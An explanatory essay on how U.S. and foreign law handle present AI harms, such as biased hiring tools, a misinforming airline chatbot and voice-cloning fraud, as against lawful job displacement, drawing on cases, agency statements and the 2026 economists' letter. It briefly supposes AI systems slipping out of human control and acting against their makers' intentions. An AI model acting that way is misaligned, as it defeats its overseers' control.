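# Present AI Harms and Future Economic Disruption: Which Laws Apply and Who Should Decide

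## Two kinds of AI problem

Artificial intelligence (AI) raises two kinds of problem that legislators, regulators and courts handle in different ways. First, AI products already harm people. A hiring tool may reject applicants because of their race, a fraudster may clone a voice, or a chatbot may give advice that leads to physical injury. Second, AI may change jobs, wages and public revenue on a large scale even if every company involved obeys the law. For both kinds of problem, Americans mainly disagree about whether laws that predate AI are enough, what to add if they are not, and who should decide.

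Derek Mobley is suing Workday, a company whose software employers use to handle job applications. According to TechTarget, Mobley identifies himself in the lawsuit as Black, disabled and over 40, and claims that Workday's algorithm repeatedly rejected him. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces the laws against job discrimination, filed a brief supporting him, affirming that those laws apply to hiring algorithms. The court must decide whether the algorithm did what Mobley alleges, but it can examine a specific series of decisions, involving a company and a person who says he was harmed, under statutes that forbid making such decisions on grounds of race, disability or age.

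Now suppose that an insurance office, two accounting firms and a hospital billing department in one town hire about forty young people a year to draft letters, check invoices and answer routine queries. AI takes over most of that work, and within two years the employers stop advertising the posts. Some of the young people who would have applied move away, others take worse-paid work, and the town collects less tax. They have no one to sue, because the employers dismissed nobody and, with no vacancies to fill, rejected nobody on account of race or age. Unemployment insurance is little help either, since in the United States it generally pays only people who have lost a job.

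Mobley's complaint, if he proves it, describes a *present harm*, an injury that AI is already causing to identifiable people. The town is going through *economic disruption*, which means large changes in jobs, wages, tax revenue or the distribution of income that AI may cause even when everyone obeys the law. The two differ mainly in whether there is a wrongdoer, not in timing, despite the word "present". The town's young people may be losing out this year, just as Mobley says he did, but no one has wronged them.

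*Existing law* means statutes and court-made rules that apply to conduct involving AI, though they weren't written for it. The obvious example in hiring is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bars job discrimination by race, sex, religion and other traits. An *expert-level system* is an AI system that does a substantial range of professional tasks as well as a skilled human specialist, or better. Much of the worry about economic disruption concerns expert-level systems, but even a crude filter on postcodes can cause a present harm.

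### Four agencies on the laws they already had

In April 2023 four federal officials took the position, in the three-page *Joint Statement on Enforcement Efforts Against Discrimination and Bias in Automated Systems*, that their agencies' legal powers cover automated systems as they cover any other business practice. The officials were Rohit Chopra of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), Kristen Clarke of the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, Charlotte Burrows of the EEOC, and Lina Khan of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices. They counted ordinary software among automated systems, so a company could not avoid enforcement by denying that its product was AI.

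They backed this up with their agencies' earlier actions. The CFPB had told lenders that using a credit model too complex or too new to explain is no defence for breaking the lending laws. Clarke's division had told a federal court that the Fair Housing Act applies to algorithms that screen tenants. The EEOC had explained how the Americans with Disabilities Act applies to hiring software, and the FTC had made firms destroy algorithms trained on data they should not have collected.

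The officials also described how a tool can discriminate even if nobody designed it to. Its training data may be unbalanced or reflect bias in past decisions, and it can pick up traits that correlate with race or sex without receiving either as an input. For instance, a hiring model that learns to favour certain postcodes may in effect be sorting by race. The tool may also be too opaque for even its developer to tell whether it is fair, or the developer may have guessed wrongly about who would use it and for what.

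Khan stated the shared position most bluntly in the CFPB release that accompanied the text: "There is no AI exemption to the laws on the books."

The four agencies asked Congress for nothing and pledged to use their existing powers. They noted that the document creates no new rights or obligations and is not enforceable. They listed opacity as a problem, since even a model's developer may not understand it, but they did not explain how a rejected applicant could get evidence about such a model. They also did not address jobs that disappear lawfully, which is reasonable because their subject was illegal conduct.

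In April 2024 the Justice Department announced that five more cabinet-level agencies had joined the pledge. All four original signatories have since left office, and the EEOC has taken its AI documents off its website. Federal agencies have retreated furthest on *disparate impact*, the rule under which an employer can be liable for a practice that harms one group more than others, even if nobody intended it to. That rule matters a great deal for algorithms because they have no intentions to prove. Workforce Bulletin's *The EEOC's Shift Away from Disparate Impact Liability* described an internal EEOC plan to close all its pending disparate-impact charges at the end of September 2025, leaving claimants to go to court themselves. In June 2026 the Justice Department went further and advised the EEOC that its disparate-impact guidelines violate the Constitution.

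The statutes, however, have not changed. The Justice Department's opinion neither amends Title VII nor ends private or state-law claims, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). The National Law Review has also reported that four states have passed their own AI employment laws, each with a different standard of liability. The legal claim in the 2023 text has therefore held up better than the promise that came with it. A person in Mobley's position can still sue, but can expect much less federal help if the discrimination was unintentional.

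### The economists' call for new institutions

Four economists organised the other text: Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford, Ajay Agrawal of the University of Toronto, Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia, on leave at the AI company Anthropic, and Tom Cunningham of METR, a research group that tests AI systems. They released it on July 13, 2026, with more than 200 signatures from economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Two days later, nearly 2,000 people had signed, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026). The signatories include Paul Krugman from the political left and Tyler Cowen and Niall Ferguson from the right. Executives and researchers at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed as individuals, but Silicon Canals pointed out that OpenAI, Google DeepMind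 and Anthropic did not sign as companies, so the text does not commit them to anything.

KSAT's *Hundreds of economists say we must act now on AI's economic impact* (2026) describes a four-sentence statement signed by hundreds of economists. The signers hold that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years". They think this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did and in far less time, and they list large-scale job losses among the risks and much higher living standards among the opportunities. They call on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to start working now to understand the economics of such AI and to build the incentives, guardrails and institutions that would "steer AI in a direction that complements humans and benefits society".

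The signers do not specify which incentives or institutions, estimate how many jobs might be lost, set any deadlines, or say how to divide the gains. Axios attributed the breadth of support to this vagueness. In a notice, UVA Darden (2026), the business school of Korinek's university, called the text one contribution to an unsettled debate. The organisers could have drawn on existing policy ideas. Two weeks earlier, the Washington think tank Brookings had published *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026), a framework for protecting workers that groups the options as brakes, steers, buffers and shifts.

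Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘We are driving in the fog’*, read the text as a demand for better information from a profession that admits it cannot predict what is coming. That reading fits the part about understanding, which almost nobody disputes, but not the part about steering, which drew the objections.

The economics writer Noah Smith declined to sign and explained why in his Noahpinion newsletter post *We must do something. This is something. Therefore, we must do this*. He found no policy in the text and expected people to treat his signature later as support for whatever policies the organisers proposed. He also thinks steering is impossible because inventors do not know whether a technology will replace workers or make them more useful. James Watt, for example, could not have said in 1765 whether the steam engine would create more jobs than it destroyed. Smith thinks a panel of experts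 overseeing AI research would reward and punish more or less at random. John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution made a similar complaint in response to an Axios notice on X, saying that policymakers would be acting "before they have any idea what they're doing".

Andrew McAfee, Brynjolfsson's longtime co-author, also refused to sign, and published an edited version of the letter in his newsletter, geekway, in a post titled *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter*. He kept the call to understand AI's economics but replaced the call for steering with one to build the capability to respond quickly once the effects appear. He argued that the effects may turn out mild, that existing guardrails and institutions may cope, and that some interventions will be mistakes.

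The organisers' answer is based on the speed of change. Korinek argues that societies had decades to adapt to steam, electricity and computers but may have only a few years to adapt to AI, so waiting for certainty means acting too late. Daron Acemoglu, the MIT economist and Nobel laureate, who helped revise the text before signing it, has a different reason. He believes the companies' present course already amounts to a plan to push people out of meaningful work, so not intervening is also a choice.

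Smith and Cochrane are right that the text contains no proposal a legislator could vote on. Their objection is weaker against preparation that leaves the technology alone, such as a plan for paying benefits if unemployment jumps, and McAfee's version is close to that kind of preparation. The remaining disagreement is about whether to influence which AI systems companies build or only prepare for what those systems do, which is a narrower question than the quarrel suggested.

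In 2023, Chopra and his fellow officials had statutes, investigators and a list of violations, and could say they needed no new law before acting, whereas the economists had no powers and no violation to point to. The two texts are compatible, but it is a mistake to apply the officials' confidence in existing law to the town. The existing institutions that McAfee suggests may be enough are, in the town's case, unemployment insurance, taxation and schools. A successful suit over a biased hiring tool is no evidence about whether those institutions can cope.

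### What expert-level ability means in 2026

Medicine offers a good recent measure of how capable these systems have become. In October 2026 Microsoft researchers published a study in *Science* of a diagnostic system called MAI-DxO, which the company presented in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026). Earlier medical AI typically took in all of a patient's symptoms and results at once and produced a diagnosis. MAI-DxO works in steps, as Lapid (2026) explained in *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor*. It decides what to ask about the patient's history and what matters in the physical examination, then which tests to order, and it revises its working diagnosis as the answers come in. A coordinating program runs the process using a simulated panel of clinical experts. Dominic King, who leads Microsoft AI's health unit, said that AI already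 gets full marks on the usual multiple-choice tests, but that these are a poor guide to practice because "no patient ever came to see me with a nice summary."

The researchers tested MAI-DxO on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. It reached the expected diagnosis in 83% of them, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), while physicians reached it in 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without. On more typical emergency-department cases, part of the same benchmark, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. A version tuned to save money diagnosed 81% of the difficult cases correctly, at less than half the estimated cost of comparison systems.

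These margins are large, and the emergency cases show that the advantage extends beyond rare conditions. However, the comparison was with individual general physicians, not teams of specialists. The cases were also simulated, so the scores don't measure treatment or whether patients would recover more often. Microsoft plans a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Diagnosis is only one of a doctor's many tasks, and the definition of an expert-level system requires it to perform a substantial range of them.

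Even a perfect benchmark score would not be enough to predict an AI tool's economic effects. Suppose a hospital has 40 physicians who spend a quarter of their hours working out diagnoses, and an AI tool halves that time. That would free an eighth of their hours, the equivalent of five physicians. The hospital could then treat more patients, shorten its waiting list, or leave five posts empty when physicians retire. Its choice would depend on demand, what insurers pay for, who is liable for a missed diagnosis, and whether the physicians trust the tool enough to use it.

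Smith's favourite example is radiology. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of modern AI, predicted that human radiologists would be obsolete within a few years. Instead, their hiring and salaries boomed because AI complemented their skills. The example shows that jobs can grow even as AI gets better at a task, but it is less reassuring about future systems. A tool that speeds up part of a job makes the person who does the rest more productive, and employers may want more such people. This protection weakens as the system does more of the job, and one that questions patients, orders tests and revises its own conclusions does much more than one that reads scans. The labour-market evidence so far is disputed. Lichtenberg cites a tracker in which employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in AI-exposed occupations shrinks by more than 4% a year, while Smith cites overall youth employment rates that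 have barely changed since before ChatGPT.

### Catastrophic risk is a separate problem

Public debate often treats a third problem, catastrophe, as part of economic disruption. Someone could deliberately use AI to do enormous damage, for example by attacking a power grid or making a biological weapon, or people could lose control of an AI system that acts against their intentions. The economists' text mentions neither danger. Yet the *New York Times* headline, reproduced in David Karpf's *On the strategic function of anodyne statements*, was "Nearly 200 Economists and Tech Leaders Warn of A.I. Threats", and a reader could easily have taken it for a warning about rogue machines. Karpf regards such letters as part of the AI industry's publicity, a way to keep people talking about how fast everything is changing. Economic disruption comes from AI that works as its makers and buyers intend,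 and may grow as the AI works better, while loss of control means that the system is not doing what they intended. The remedies also differ, since testing dangerous systems before release and guarding them against theft would not help the town's young people, and a generous income scheme would not stop an attack on the grid. Smith, who refused to sign, also separates the two problems. He considers AI a very severe security threat that demands action, but thinks that on the economy the right course may be to do nothing.

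## Sorting a problem: is it a legal wrong, a lawful loss or a forecast?

A single dispute about AI can involve both a legal wrong and an economic loss, which need different remedies. According to Reuters' *Meta employees’ lawsuit shows that if AI fires you, proving it is ...* (2026), employees of Meta claim that the company used discriminatory AI tools to choose whom to lay off. If they are right, Meta broke the law in choosing them. But it may still have been free to cut the same number of jobs, and workers chosen fairly would also have lost theirs.

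Five questions, in this order, do most of that work:

1. Has the harm happened?
2. Can anyone name the injured person?
3. Did someone breach a legal duty?
4. Could a court or regulator repair the damage?
5. Would the problem remain if every company obeyed the law?

The answers sort problems under three labels. A *legal wrong* is damage caused by breaching a duty. A *lawful loss* is damage without a breach. A *forecast* is damage that hasn't happened yet, whether or not the conduct causing it would be legal. Present harms are legal wrongs that have already hurt someone. Economic disruption consists of lawful losses, some already happening and some still forecasts.

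The evidence to look for depends on whether the harm has happened. A fraud victim can produce bank statements, but a forecast depends on a model and its assumptions, so those assumptions need checking. Judges can sometimes forbid an unlawful act before it does damage. The Meta employees sought such an order, but The News International's *Can you prove AI fired you?* (2026) reported that Judge William Orrick declined in July 2026 to block 26 disputed terminations.

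A private lawsuit also needs a plaintiff. In the town whose employers stopped advertising junior posts, we can count the forty vacancies lost each year but can't identify the people who would have filled them. Regulators have more freedom. The FTC, for instance, didn't need a list of victims to make companies destroy improperly trained algorithms.

The duty has to come from a specific rule. Harsh conduct by a company or a lot of damage is not enough.

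Even a clear breach of the law may go without a remedy. The Meta employees could not prove discrimination without knowing how the company chose people, and, as Orrick said, "They were not in the rooms". Cost is another obstacle. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), a guide for legislators from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), points out that a group can suffer harms that are large in total but individually too small to justify a lawsuit. One kind of *legal gap* exists when the law forbids a harm but offers no workable way to prove, punish or repair it.

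The last question is what harm would remain if every company complied perfectly with the law. Voice-cloning fraud would disappear, but the town's forty vacancies would not come back. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025) argues that harm often comes from the way models, institutions and incentives interact, even if none of them is a problem in isolation. The paper supports this with argument rather than data, but it fits the town. Each employer there made a sensible decision about its own office work, and the young people lost their way into employment because all the employers did so at about the same time.

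### Loss without a legal injury

Lawyers call a lawful loss *damnum absque injuria*, or damage without injury. "Injury" here means the violation of a right, so a person can lose everything without suffering a legal injury.

The U.S. Supreme Court set out the rule at length in *Alabama Power Co. v. Ickes* (1938). The federal government had agreed to provide loans and grants to four Alabama municipalities to build their own electricity systems. Alabama Power already served all four under non-exclusive franchises, and it sued to stop the payments because the new systems would take its customers. It argued that the federal official in charge had no lawful authority to make the payments. The Court did not decide that question. State law allowed the municipalities to sell electricity, so the company would lose business only to lawful competition, and it had no "right to be immune from lawful municipal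 competition" for the Court to protect.

Justice George Sutherland, who wrote the opinion, illustrated the rule with two grocers. John Doe runs a grocery store. Richard Roe wants to open a rival one and asks to borrow the money from a manufacturer whose charter does not allow such loans. A shareholder of the manufacturer could sue to stop the loan, but Doe could not, even if the new store would ruin him and both lender and borrower expected it to. Otherwise, Sutherland warned, innumerable people could bring similar suits over lawful conduct that hurt them. He said the case would be different if it involved conspiracy, fraud, malice or coercion.

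A year later fourteen electricity companies tried again, this time against the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal corporation that sold power from its dams. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Tennessee Power Co. v. T. V. A*, the government side admitted that its competition would do the companies substantial damage, but still won. The Court listed four sources of a legal right: property, contract, tort (the law of civil wrongs) and a statute that grants a privilege. It added that whether utilities may compete at all is a matter of state policy, which a legislature can change. Go Syfert's *Tennessee Elec. Power Co. v. Tennessee Valley Auth*, a page that tracks later citations of the case, shows a Georgia court still citing the rule on competition as authority in 2025.

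The Court's list explains why most *displacement*, the loss of a job or of hiring because AI does the work, never gets to trial. Consider an illustrator whose clients switch to an image generator. She has no property right in their business, and they have usually signed no contract to keep hiring her. The generator's maker commits no tort simply by offering a cheaper product, and no statute reserves illustration for humans.

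Employees have contracts, but in the United States these rarely protect them from being replaced by AI. Most employment there is "at will", so an employer can end it for any lawful reason, and Recruiting News Network's *Is Replacing Employees With AI a Lawful Reason to Terminate Workers* concludes that replacing someone with AI is lawful in most cases. The law firm Fox Rothschild's *The AI Workforce Shift Is Here* (2026) tells employers that AI layoffs fall under the same rules as any others, including the discrimination statutes and the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act. These rules give workers a right to fair treatment during a layoff but no right to keep the job. Under the WARN Act, for example, an employer with at least 100 employees must give 60 days' notice before laying off 50 or more at one location, but can then go ahead with the layoffs. New York's version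 covers smaller employers and also requires them to disclose whether AI influenced the layoff, according to SHRM's *New York State Requires Employers to Disclose AI-Related Layoffs*.

One objection is that the rule suits rival businesses better than workers. Alabama Power could cut its prices to keep its customers, but a billing clerk cannot offer to work for what software costs. That is a reasonable argument for giving clerks a new right, but Sutherland's reason for caution applies even more strongly to judges who might create one. If losing work to a cheaper method were grounds for a lawsuit, typists could have sued the makers of word processors.

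In copyright, judges disagree about where lawful competition begins. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup, deciding a case that authors had brought against Anthropic, compared training a model on books with teaching schoolchildren to write well, which might also lead to a flood of competing books. He thought the Copyright Act was not concerned with that kind of competition. Two days later Vince Chhabria, another judge of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, rejected the comparison in a case against Meta. He gave more weight to the harm that copying does to the market for the original work than to the purpose of the copying. Copyright Alliance's *Fair Use Decision Fumbles Training Analysis but Sends Clear Piracy Message*, a commentary from a group that campaigns for copyright owners, calls Alsup's analogy absurd because of the speed and scale at which AI produces text.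 The illustrator's position therefore depends partly on whether the developer was allowed to copy her pictures for training. She can sue for copyright infringement if it was not, but otherwise she has lost her commissions to lawful competition.

### The same dismissal under other countries' laws

EHangzhou's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026) reports that a Chinese worker named Zhou lost his job to AI and won in court. Zhou joined a technology company in Hangzhou in November 2022 and checked the output of language models for 25,000 yuan a month, about $3,640. When the models took over the work, the company offered him a lower post at 15,000 yuan. When he refused, the company ended his contract and offered 311,695 yuan in compensation. Chinese law lets an employer end a contract after a "major change in the objective circumstances", but the appeal court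 held that this typically means events such as a relocation or merger. The court also found that the company had not shown that the contract was impossible to perform, and it ruled the alternative post unreasonable because of the pay cut.

An arbitration panel in Beijing had already ruled in favor of a map-data worker in a similar dispute. Pak (2026) reports in *A tech worker in China is laid off and replaced by AI* that the panel regarded the switch to AI as a business choice and said the company was making its employee bear the consequences.

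A later case in Guangzhou suggests that TechTarget overstates the Hangzhou ruling when it says Chinese companies can't use AI as a reason for reducing headcount. *公司以“AI替岗”裁员，法官详解为何解雇违法* (2026), a report by China National Radio's news site, 央广网, covers the dismissal of a graphic designer named Wei, whose employer said AI could do the work. Wei won about 35,000 yuan in extra compensation. But the judge, Chen Shiyuan, explained that courts must decide case by case, asking whether AI's takeover of that particular job, in that industry, was irresistible, unforeseeable and beyond the employer's reasonable control. Wei's employer had created broader design jobs in the same reorganisation, so it evidently still needed designers, and it could not prove that it had offered Wei one of those jobs or any training.

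Australia's Fair Work Commission also found for a displaced worker, on narrower grounds. A crane company abolished the job of a contracts administrator who earned A$155,000 a year, and gave AI as one reason. According to Information Age's *Worker on $155k wins unfair dismissal over AI* (2026), the company had in effect already decided when it held its only meeting with him, which lasted 30 minutes at most, and it turned him down for a vacancy he could have filled. The Commission awarded him almost A$18,000 because of the poor consultation and the refused vacancy, but did not object to the use of AI. French employers are in a stronger position because French law lists technological change among the valid grounds for economic dismissal, according to Le Recul's *En Chine, licencier un salarié remplacé par l'IA est illégal*.

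So a worker who loses a job to AI may have suffered a legal wrong in Hangzhou and a lawful loss in Ohio. But Zhou and Wei could sue only because they had contracts. The town's young people had none, so they would have had no such claim in China either. Strict dismissal rules may even encourage employers to save on staff by not hiring, the form of displacement that courts are least able to address.

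### Time and legality are separate

Whether damage has happened and whether it is lawful are independent questions, so there are four possible combinations. The table places six cases.

| | Unlawful | Lawful |
|---|---|---|
| **Present** | A fraudster clones a voice to get money. A hiring tool rejects applicants because of their race. | Employers hire fewer beginners. An illustrator loses commissions to an image generator. |
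| **Future** | An attacker uses AI to black out a regional power grid. | AI moves income from wages to profits, and the payroll-tax base shrinks. |

The cloned voice is the simplest case. A woman hears her son's voice on the phone asking for $5,000, and she sends it. The harm has happened, she can say exactly what she lost, and the caller broke the law. But she may never get the money back, because the caller may be anonymous or abroad. Curl and Rozenshtein observe that ordinary enforcement needs a defendant whom a court can identify and reach.

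Weaker entry-level hiring counts as a present AI harm only if AI is already a cause of it, which economists dispute. If it is, people are losing work now even though no employer has broken a rule.

Sorting problems into "now" and "later" leaves no proper place for a loss that is happening now but is lawful, as when a graduate can't find a first job this year. Someone who uses that split will probably put fraud and discrimination under "now" and jobs under "later", which makes the graduate's problem part of a debate about the 2030s. Or they will put the graduate under "now" with the fraud victim and promise to enforce the law, even if no one has broken it.

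An American employer and its workers together pay payroll taxes of 15.3% of ordinary wages towards Social Security and Medicare. For ten clerks earning $50,000 each, that comes to $76,500 a year. If the employer replaces them with software, that money stops unless the clerks find similar pay elsewhere. The company may owe more tax on its profits, but corporate income tax does not go into the Social Security fund. The loss is lawful because nobody has evaded tax. One office makes no difference to the national accounts, and a claim that enough offices will do the same to affect them is a forecast.

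An attack on the grid is already a crime, so legislators gain little by forbidding it again. Curl and Rozenshtein argue that prevention is more valuable when damage is hard to reverse or happens too fast to respond to. A blackout that cuts power to hospitals meets both conditions, and a prison sentence afterwards would not undo the deaths. Because the attack is unlawful, someone would be to blame, but that doesn't mean a court is the best place to deal with the problem.

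A problem can also move from one category to another. Tennessee's ELVIS Act extended artists' publicity rights to AI-generated voices, creating the kind of statutory right that the electricity companies lacked. A singer who loses work to an imitation can now have a claim, where previously they might have had no remedy. A forecast can also become a present loss, as the shrinking payroll-tax base will once tax receipts fall.

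### Other ways to draw the line

Curl and Rozenshtein sort problems by type of harm. They wrote for legislators, and state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150. Their six categories are disinformation, bias in automated decisions, privacy and surveillance, economic harm from automation, security threats, and psychological harm. They acknowledge that the categories leave things out and overlap. When a company uses AI to charge customers different prices, for example, it may invade privacy, cost people money and discriminate.

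*Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026) divides AI risks into two groups. *Proximate* risks, such as disinformation, algorithmic bias and cybercrime, are near-term, fairly tractable and come from existing systems. A government can in principle deal with them through domestic regulation, oversight of platforms and cooperation from companies. *Structural* risks, such as the concentration of power in a few states or companies, are longer-term and harder to deal with, and they need international coordination. Iluobe and Selvan devised these categories to study 35 speeches and statements by African governments and the African Union, along with national AI strategies. They present the division as a rule of thumb that the field has not adopted.

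*Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) argues against researchers' habit of labelling AI problems near-term or long-term. These labels mix up how advanced the AI is, how far ahead its effects reach, how certain they are and how extreme, all of which are matters of degree. Today's systems can have effects that last for decades, for example if biased algorithms entrench inequality, and a two-way split makes such effects easy to overlook. It also leads people to misread each other. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI with a survey in which experts did not expect it soon, although Bostrom's argument never depended on its being close.

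Applied to the six cases, the three schemes give roughly these results:

| Case | Type of harm | Proximate or structural | Four scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice-cloning fraud | Disinformation or security | Proximate | Current AI, immediate, certain, small |
| Biased hiring tool | Bias | Proximate | Current AI, possibly lasting, fairly certain, varied in size |
| Fewer beginners hired | Economic | Proximate | Current AI, possibly lasting, disputed, potentially large |
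| Illustrator's lost commissions | Economic | Proximate | Current AI, immediate, fairly certain, small |
| Attack on the grid | Security | Proximate, as cybercrime | Current or better AI, sudden, uncertain, extreme |
| Shrinking payroll-tax base | Economic | Unclear | Better AI, distant, uncertain, large |

LawAI's categories are useful for finding the relevant experts and the typical trade-offs. But the economic category combines losses that have already happened, forecasts, and the ELVIS Act, which gives people a right to sue. Knowing that a problem is economic therefore doesn't tell a legislator whether it is a matter for a prosecutor or the treasury. The guide tells readers to ask whether regulation is the right tool, and suggests alternatives including technical standards, government purchasing, antitrust and market pressure. It doesn't suggest taxes or benefits, which are the obvious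 candidates for the town.

The distinction between proximate and structural risks works least well for jobs. Iluobe and Selvan count labour-market disruption among the proximate risks, yet they also match their structural group to the socioeconomic part of a large catalogue of AI risks. If weaker hiring is a proximate risk, domestic regulation should be able to address it fairly easily, but it isn't clear what a regulator would order the town's employers to do. The payroll-tax base fits neither group, because it is a long-term problem but a national parliament can change the tax without waiting for an international agreement.

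Prunkl and Whittlestone give the most informative description of each case, and their objection also applies to the rows of the two-by-two table. Weaker hiring is a present loss, but a person who misses a first job at 22 may still be earning less at 35, so calling the loss "present" leaves out part of the damage. Prunkl and Whittlestone's four scales don't cover legality. The defrauded woman and the illustrator score almost the same on all four, although only one of them has someone to sue. That omission is reasonable in a paper about how researchers choose what to study, but a person choosing a remedy also has to ask about legality.

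### The cost of a wrong label

Treating a lawful loss as a legal wrong wastes effort and raises false hopes. If a state responds to weak youth hiring by giving its discrimination agency more investigators, they may well catch more biased tools, but employers will not reopen jobs they closed lawfully. A displaced worker who makes the same mistake and sues will pay a lawyer and lose, because under Alabama Power a loss without a legal wrong gives no right to sue.

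The opposite mistake, treating a legal wrong as general economic change, helps wrongdoers. An employer that used a biased tool to pick people for dismissal would rather describe the dismissals as part of AI's effect on work, and a legislature that accepts that description may appoint a commission on the future of employment. Curl and Rozenshtein report that most states are still at the advisory stage on economic harm. That may be sensible for the payroll-tax base, but it would be a poor answer to the Meta employees, who need evidence about how the company chose them and have limited time to sue.

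Some remedies restrict more than the problem requires. Curl and Rozenshtein suggest that controls on computer chips become more valuable when harm is diffuse and no single defendant is responsible. Weaker hiring fits that description, but so do many other problems, and chip controls can't distinguish between uses. According to the guide itself, restricting advanced chips constrains medical research and climate modelling as much as weapons development. A government that limited chips to protect invoice clerks would also hold back that research.

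Confusing a forecast with a present loss can lead officials to act too early or too late. A treasury that raises taxes today to replace payroll revenue it expects to lose in ten years may be making up for a loss that never happens. But if officials treat weaker hiring as a forecast when it has already begun, they will wait for better models while successive years of school-leavers fail to find a first job. A programme that starts five years later will come too late for most of them.

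## Applying existing law to a present harm

After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. According to its answer, he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. But Air Canada did not refund the discount after travel, according to another page of the site. Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online body for small disputes, and in February 2024 he won C$812.02, including interest and fees.

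Moffatt's case was small and fairly easy, so it clearly shows the steps anyone with a present harm must go through. The *conduct* was a chatbot's false statement about a refund. The *duty* came from the law of negligent misrepresentation, which requires a business to take reasonable care that what it tells customers is accurate. The *defendant* was the airline, and the tribunal rejected its suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Moffatt had a screenshot as *evidence*. He established *causation* by showing that he relied on the chatbot's answer when he bought his tickets, and the *remedy* was roughly the difference between the two fares.

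Choosing a defendant is harder when several companies helped build or use the system. One may have trained the model, another built it into a product and sold it, and an employer or hospital used it on the injured person. The employer or hospital often owes that person the most direct duty but may not know why the system acted as it did, while the developer knows more but may owe the person no duty. Contracts between the companies can settle which of them ultimately pays, but they don't bind an injured person who never signed them.

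### What a selection rate can prove

American law recognises two kinds of job discrimination, which require different evidence. *Disparate treatment* means treating people differently because of a protected trait, and the plaintiff must show intent. In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup agreed to pay $365,000 after the EEOC accused it of programming its recruitment software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. An applicant had noticed the problem by applying twice with different birth dates. The use of software didn't change the legal analysis, because people had chosen the age limits.

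An employer can be liable for *disparate impact* without intending to discriminate. The Supreme Court recognised this in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), where a North Carolina electricity company required a high-school diploma and test scores for its better jobs. Those requirements kept out far more Black workers than white ones, and the company had not shown that they predicted performance. Congress wrote the rule into Title VII in 1991. A plaintiff must first show that a specific practice causes a disparity. The employer can then defend the practice by proving that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even then, the plaintiff can win by identifying a less discriminatory method that the employer refused to adopt.

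Federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb for judging the disparity in 1978. Under this *four-fifths rule*, they generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. Suppose a warehouse company's screening tool passes 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The women's rate is about 67% of the men's, which is below the 80% threshold. The tool would have had to pass at least 48 women to meet the threshold.

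The ratio does not reflect the number of applicants. If the tool favored neither group and passed half of everyone, a gap of 20 or more between two groups of 100 would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. If it passed 6 of 10 men and 4 of 10 women, the ratio would still be 0.67, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about half the time. In a large pool, the ratio can instead make a real disparity look acceptable. With 10,000 applicants of each sex and pass rates of 60% for men and 55% for women, the ratio is 0.92, but chance is not a plausible explanation for 500 fewer women passing. Courts therefore also consider statistical significance, and an employer can lose even if its ratio is above 0.8.

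The jobs that people apply for can also mislead. Suppose the warehouse has two vacancies:

| Job | Men passed | Women passed | Pass rate for each sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packer | 56 of 80 | 28 of 40 | 70% |
| Forklift driver | 4 of 20 | 12 of 60 | 20% |
| Both jobs | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 60% for men, 40% for women |

The overall ratio is again 0.67, but within each job the tool passes men and women at the same rate. The gap arises because more women applied for the job that few applicants of either sex got. Investigators who pooled all the applications would blame the tool for the gap.

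If the gap remains after these checks, the plaintiff has evidence of a disparity but hasn't yet won, because the tool may measure something the job requires, such as a forklift licence. The ratio is also poor evidence of intent, which affects the remedies available. Under Title VII, a plaintiff who wins a disparate-impact case can recover back pay or get a court order to change the practice, but Congress reserved compensatory and punitive damages for intentional discrimination.

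### Mobley's case against a software vendor

Mobley is trying to prove disparate impact against Workday, which was not the employer for any of the jobs he sought. He has a finance degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college, and says he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform since 2017 without success. One was a job at Hewlett Packard much like the contract work he was already doing there. He applied for another, at the insurer Unum, at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50 a.m. He also alleges that the personality tests some employers required put people with anxiety and depression, like him, at a disadvantage.

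Mobley brought claims under Title VII, the Age Discrimination in Employment Act and the Americans with Disabilities Act. All three cover employers and employment agencies, but Workday says it is only a software vendor. Judge Rita Lin dismissed his first complaint in January 2024 because he had not shown that Workday was an employment agency, according to Proskauer's *Job Applicant's Algorithmic Bias Discrimination Lawsuit Survives Motion to Dismiss*. Mobley then argued that Workday acted as the employers' agent.

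Lin accepted that argument in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). Each statute's definition of an employer includes "any agent" of an employer. Lin reasoned that a company can become an agent when employers hand over a function they would traditionally perform themselves. She counted rejecting applicants as such a function, whether a person or a program does it. But if an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by birth date and reject everyone over 40, she reasoned, the spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent, because the program takes no part in deciding whom to hire.

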